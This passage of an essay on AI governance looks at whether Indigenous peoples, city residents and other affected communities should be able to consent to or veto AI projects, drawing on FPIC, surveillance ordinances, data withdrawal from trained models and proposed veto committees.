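- **Informed** means that people receive accurate information in a language they understand, including the possible harms and whether the project can be reversed. Their institutions also need enough money and expertise to assess it.

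The consent belongs to the people as a whole, so individual members cannot give or refuse it on their own. By this standard, the video consent of four elders could not count as the consent of the San, even if it was valid for the elders individually.

It is less clear whether a refusal is final. Under Article 32, states are to consult "in order to obtain" consent before they approve a project that affects Indigenous land or resources. A government could read this as a duty only to seek consent. The Expert Mechanism reads it more strongly, as a right to influence the outcome, based on a wider freedom to accept or refuse. Canada did not endorse the declaration at first, partly out of concern that Article 32 might give Aboriginal peoples a veto, according to Global CSR Monitor's *Free, Prior and Informed Consent of Indigenous Peoples*. The United Nations' *Report on the study on implementing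 free, prior and informed consent* (2023) acknowledges that experts still debate whether such consent is a right, a principle or a safeguard.

Applying the standard to AI is also difficult because Article 32 is about territory. It would plainly cover a data centre on tribal land. It fits less well when a company on another continent trains a model on recordings of the tribe's elders, and the declaration primarily addresses states. Indigenous groups and their supporters want to close this gap. In September 2026, Park's *AI Governance Shaped by Indigenous Peoples* called for Indigenous peoples to have meaningful authority over how AI systems use their data, languages and knowledge.

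### City councils and surveillance tools

Several American cities have laws that require the police and other departments to get the elected city council's approval before they buy or use surveillance technology. Oakland passed such a law in 2018 and San Francisco in 2019. Typically the department first publishes a report on what the tool does, what it costs and whom it might harm, along with a draft policy for its use. The council then holds a public hearing and votes. It can refuse the tool or attach conditions. If it approves the tool, the department has to report on its use every year.

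Under such a law, Pittsburgh's residents would have heard about the predictive policing trial before it began. The law also makes the department responsible for asking, so residents do not have to discover the system first.

The residents the police watch most closely still do not have the power to stop a project themselves. They can speak at the hearing, but the council represents the whole city, and people in safer neighbourhoods may vote for more cameras elsewhere. Oakland's privacy commission reviews each proposal but only advises. Voters can also weaken the law, as San Francisco's did in 2024 when they allowed the police to use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy for approval.

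### Why data is hard to take out of a trained model

The Havasupai could at least get back their remaining blood samples, but if a community withdraws its data from an AI project, the developer may be able to delete every file and still have a model trained on them.

Engineers train a model by showing it examples in batches and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, a little after each one. In the simplest form of training, each adjustment is

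new weights = old weights − step size × gradient,

where the gradient describes how the model's error on that batch would change if the weights changed. Each adjustment starts from the weights that all the earlier batches produced. If a tribe's recordings were in the hundredth batch, they influenced the hundred-and-first adjustment and every later one. Subtracting the hundredth adjustment at the end would not undo this, because the later ones would have been different without it.

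As with OpenAI's Whisper, the only sure remedy is to retrain the model without the recordings. Retraining a large language model can cost many millions of dollars. Cheaper methods alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data, but it is hard to prove that they have worked, and researchers have sometimes recovered material that had supposedly been removed.

Developers can make withdrawal easier if they plan for it. For example, they could divide the training data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the answers. If all of a tribe's recordings are in one part, developers have to retrain only that part's model. The combined system may be less accurate, though, because no model has learned from all the data. Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and use the tribe's recordings to train a small add-on, which they can later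 delete.

Neither arrangement can recall copies already downloaded, or remove what a model learned about the same language from other sources. A right to withdraw data is therefore most useful before training begins, and after that a community would need a say over the model itself.

### A "Right to AI"

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that everyone affected by AI should have a "Right to AI", meaning a right to help govern it. They contrasted this with narrower rights that individuals exercise on their own, such as the right to an explanation of a decision. They modelled it on the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's "right to the city", the idea that residents should shape a city together rather than leave it to planners and markets.

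Advocates of community participation have given four arguments for it. People should have a say in decisions that affect them. Minorities need protection from systems built on majority data. If a few companies filter what everyone reads, people may lose some ability to form their own views. And the public produces much of the data that companies use to train AI.

Mushkani and colleagues reduced the eight rungs of Arnstein's ladder to four tiers. In the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a survey. In the second, companies collect feedback but keep control, and in the third, governments set binding rules. In the highest, citizens govern AI through bodies such as assemblies and cooperatives that own the training data, though specialists would still handle technical questions in fields such as aviation.

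The proposal is less clear about how a community would reach the top level of participation. Mushkani and colleagues recommended local AI councils that begin as advisers and may gain authority over time. Amsterdam's Participation Council also began as an adviser, and the city abolished it. Mushkani and colleagues answered critics who prefer to rely on markets or the state by arguing that markets neglect people with little money to spend and that local bodies can adapt national rules to local needs. These arguments support adding participation to regulation, but they do not establish whose decision should stand when a local body and a government disagree.

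*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work in Montréal, suggests more practically that cities should periodically recommission their AI systems. If a system expired unless the city renewed it, its supporters would have to make the case for keeping it, and critics would not need the power to stop it.

### Five votes out of eight

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, proposed a formal veto and wrote a sample charter for the university committee that would hold it. The committee could block the transfer or use of research for certain purposes, such as autonomous weapons without meaningful human control or mass surveillance of ethnic minorities, but not the research itself or its publication. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative could start a case, and the committee would have 30 days to decide.

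The panel would have eight members with equal votes: three faculty researchers, two ethicists or policy experts, two community representatives and one legal expert. A veto would need five votes, so the two community representatives could not block anything on their own. Their votes could change the outcome only if exactly three or four of the other six members supported the veto.

| Other members who want a veto | Both community members want it | Both oppose it |
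|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | No veto | No veto |
| 3 | **Veto** | No veto |
| 4 | **Veto** | No veto |
| 5 or 6 | Veto | Veto |

The two community members decide the result only if three or four of the other six favour a veto. If each of those six voted by coin toss, this would happen in 35 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 55 per cent of the time, so the two seats carry some influence.

However, real members are unlikely to vote at random. The three faculty members work for a university that may earn money from licensing the research. If all three oppose a veto, the community representatives need the votes of both ethicists and the lawyer. A single dissenter would leave the veto with four votes, and it would fail. The six other members could also impose a veto that both community representatives opposed.

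Sahoo and colleagues argued that affected populations should "directly hold veto authority" and that a community's objection should block a project. Their charter falls well short of this. It gives communities a quarter of the committee's seats, a smaller share than the five of eleven that Philadelphia's residents won in the 1960s. An easy fix would be to let the two community members jointly suspend a transfer until an appeals board hears the case. The paper already includes such a board, which could reverse the committee's vetoes.

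Sahoo and colleagues also offered a simple mathematical model of why ethics reviews fail without a veto. If *n* people share responsibility and each coordinates with the others with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

α^(n − 1) / n.

With their values of six people and α = 0.95, this is about 13 per cent. They assume it is 100 per cent with a veto, so the model illustrates their argument without testing it. A committee that needs five votes would also have to coordinate.

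### A record of what became of each contribution

*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a "Participation Ledger", a shared record that links each contribution to any changes developers made because of it. This would make it harder to ignore people quietly. Suppose residents point out that a program for picturing new public spaces keeps leaving out wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger would store their comment, the developers' correction and a test that anyone can repeat. If a later version failed the test, an authorised community representative could issue a "voucher" to pause that function until the developers fixed it.

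For his design, Mushkani examined documents from four urban AI projects. Only one reported how it paid participants, and none fully explained which contributions had led to which changes. In Amsterdam, a ledger linking contributions to changes would have shown that the model was changed in response to the Participation Council's objection to age as a variable, but that nothing was changed in response to its advice to stop.

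The voucher works only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it, for example in a purchasing contract. It could pause a city's use of a program but not the supplier's sales to other cities. The ledger can also record that someone has withdrawn consent, but this does not remove their data from a trained model. Mushkani has not yet reported using the ledger in a working public service, and warns that organisations might fill it in for show.

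### Consent, risk and bargaining power

One argument for a right to stop a project is based on consent. A person may refuse to join a medical study, however useful the study, and the Havasupai case suggests that a group needs similar protection when researchers study it as a group. But governments do many things without each person's consent, such as collecting taxes and checking benefit claims. Consent is therefore a strong reason to let a community withdraw its data or end a study of itself, but a weaker reason to let it block a public service that other people also use.

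Another argument is that those who bear the risk should decide whether to take it. If a fraud model is wrong, an honest applicant has to explain a bank statement to an investigator, while the official who approved the model loses nothing. The reply is that stopping a system also creates risks, often for different people. Removing a child-welfare score may make a parent safer but not a child in a dangerous home. Bearing a risk gives people a strong claim to take part in the decision, but not to make it alone when other groups are also at risk.

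The cases best support the argument from bargaining power. An organisation that needs a community's agreement has a reason to ask early and to change its plans, even if the community never uses its veto. Norwegian unions could threaten to strike once a collective agreement had run out, whereas Amsterdam's advisers could withhold only their attendance. A developer facing a veto may simply go to a more compliant community, but developers can already do that without one. A community may also hold up a good project to win something unrelated, though limiting the veto to stated harms, as in Sahoo and colleagues' charter, would make that harder.

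### Four objections

The most common objection is that nobody can say who speaks for a community. Kabata gives the example of the South African San Council, which covers only one of the countries where San people live. Research in South Africa found that San people there made their own decisions without referring to the council. A council with a veto could block a study that the people concerned want to join.

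Researchers who refuse to deal with a council also choose who speaks for the community. In the genome study they chose four elders. Deciding who speaks for a community is easiest for peoples with their own governments, such as the Havasupai, and hardest for groups with no common institution, such as welfare applicants or disabled people. For these groups, a city could elect a panel or choose one by lot. The panel would have a weaker claim to speak for everyone than a tribal government does, which is a good reason to let it delay a project but not veto it.

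A second objection is that stopping a project can hurt people who would have benefited from it. In *The Ethics of Our Inquiry* (2014), the law professor Hank Greely recalled that Texas had stored blood spots from about five million newborns without asking their parents. When parents learned that researchers had used the samples, some sued. The state then made consent compulsory for research, and the existing samples had to be burned. Whatever researchers could have learned from them about childhood disease is lost, including to families who would gladly have contributed.

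The loss was real, but it happened because Texas did not seek consent at the start. If it had, it could have kept the samples that parents agreed to share. The example also shows why a stop should be reversible where possible. Sealing data for five years, rather than destroying it, lets a community reconsider later.

Stopping a project may also preserve something worse. When Amsterdam dropped its algorithm, it went back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased too. A right to stop new systems but not old practices favours the status quo, which marginalised communities have particular reason to dislike. The same test should apply to both. A body that can suspend an algorithm should also be able to demand figures on the process the algorithm would replace, and a suspension could expire unless the body renews it.

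Finally, elected politicians may object that a veto lets a small group overrule the public. This objection is weak against Indigenous peoples, whose claim rests on self-determination. The Expert Mechanism traces the principle of their consent back to treaties they made with states as separate political communities. The objection is stronger against a committee of welfare recipients who want to overrule a city council they helped elect.

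Even so, democracies limit what majorities can do to minorities, and an elected council can choose to share its authority. A reasonable compromise would let the affected group suspend a system until the elected council had debated the group's objections and voted in public, with reasons, on whether to continue. In Amsterdam, this would have brought the advisers' letter before the city council well ahead of the pilot. The council might still have approved the pilot, but it would have had to justify the decision publicly.

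Sahoo and colleagues also warned that a government could take control of a veto body and use it to suppress research into its own wrongdoing. They argued that some risk of abuse is better than no restraint, and relied on public records, appeals and yearly reviews to reduce that risk. They also exempted research and publication from the veto, which is probably the better protection.

### When the answer is no

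When a team asks a community whether it wants a system and the community says no, the team has answered its question, although researchers tend to treat a refusal as a failed project. The answer could save another team the same work, and it may reveal what people want instead, as it did in the child-welfare workshops.

Academic publishing leaves little room for projects that end in a community's refusal, and Delgado and colleagues' review contained none. Funders could pay for the first conversations separately and accept a documented refusal as a completed project. Researchers would then have less reason to keep asking until somebody agreed. Researchers would also need the community's permission to publish its reasons, since a group may not want to explain itself to the next developer.

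Being asked to take part in research is itself a burden. First Nations people have complained of being "Researched to Death", often in studies whose results never came back to them. A right to stop a project adds to the work, because people have to read proposals, attend meetings and understand a technology well enough to judge it. The San Council promises to manage its approval process only as far as its resources allow. Sahoo and colleagues' sample charter gives two community members 30 days to assess a case alongside professors and a lawyer, and does not mention pay.

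*Co-Defining Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Priorities for First Nations People* (Lovo, 2026) describes about a year of preparatory visits and meetings in Manitoba before a single day of discussion with some 70 participants. The participants concluded that First Nations should lead health AI for their own people, and that it should support human care rather than replace it.

Communities could more easily use a right to stop a project if they had money for staff, interpreters and independent advisers. Mushkani's ledger includes credits that would pay people whenever a test they contributed proved useful again, though he warned that payment can pressure people to take part. Some communities will still have more urgent things to do than review software, and developers should not count their silence as consent.
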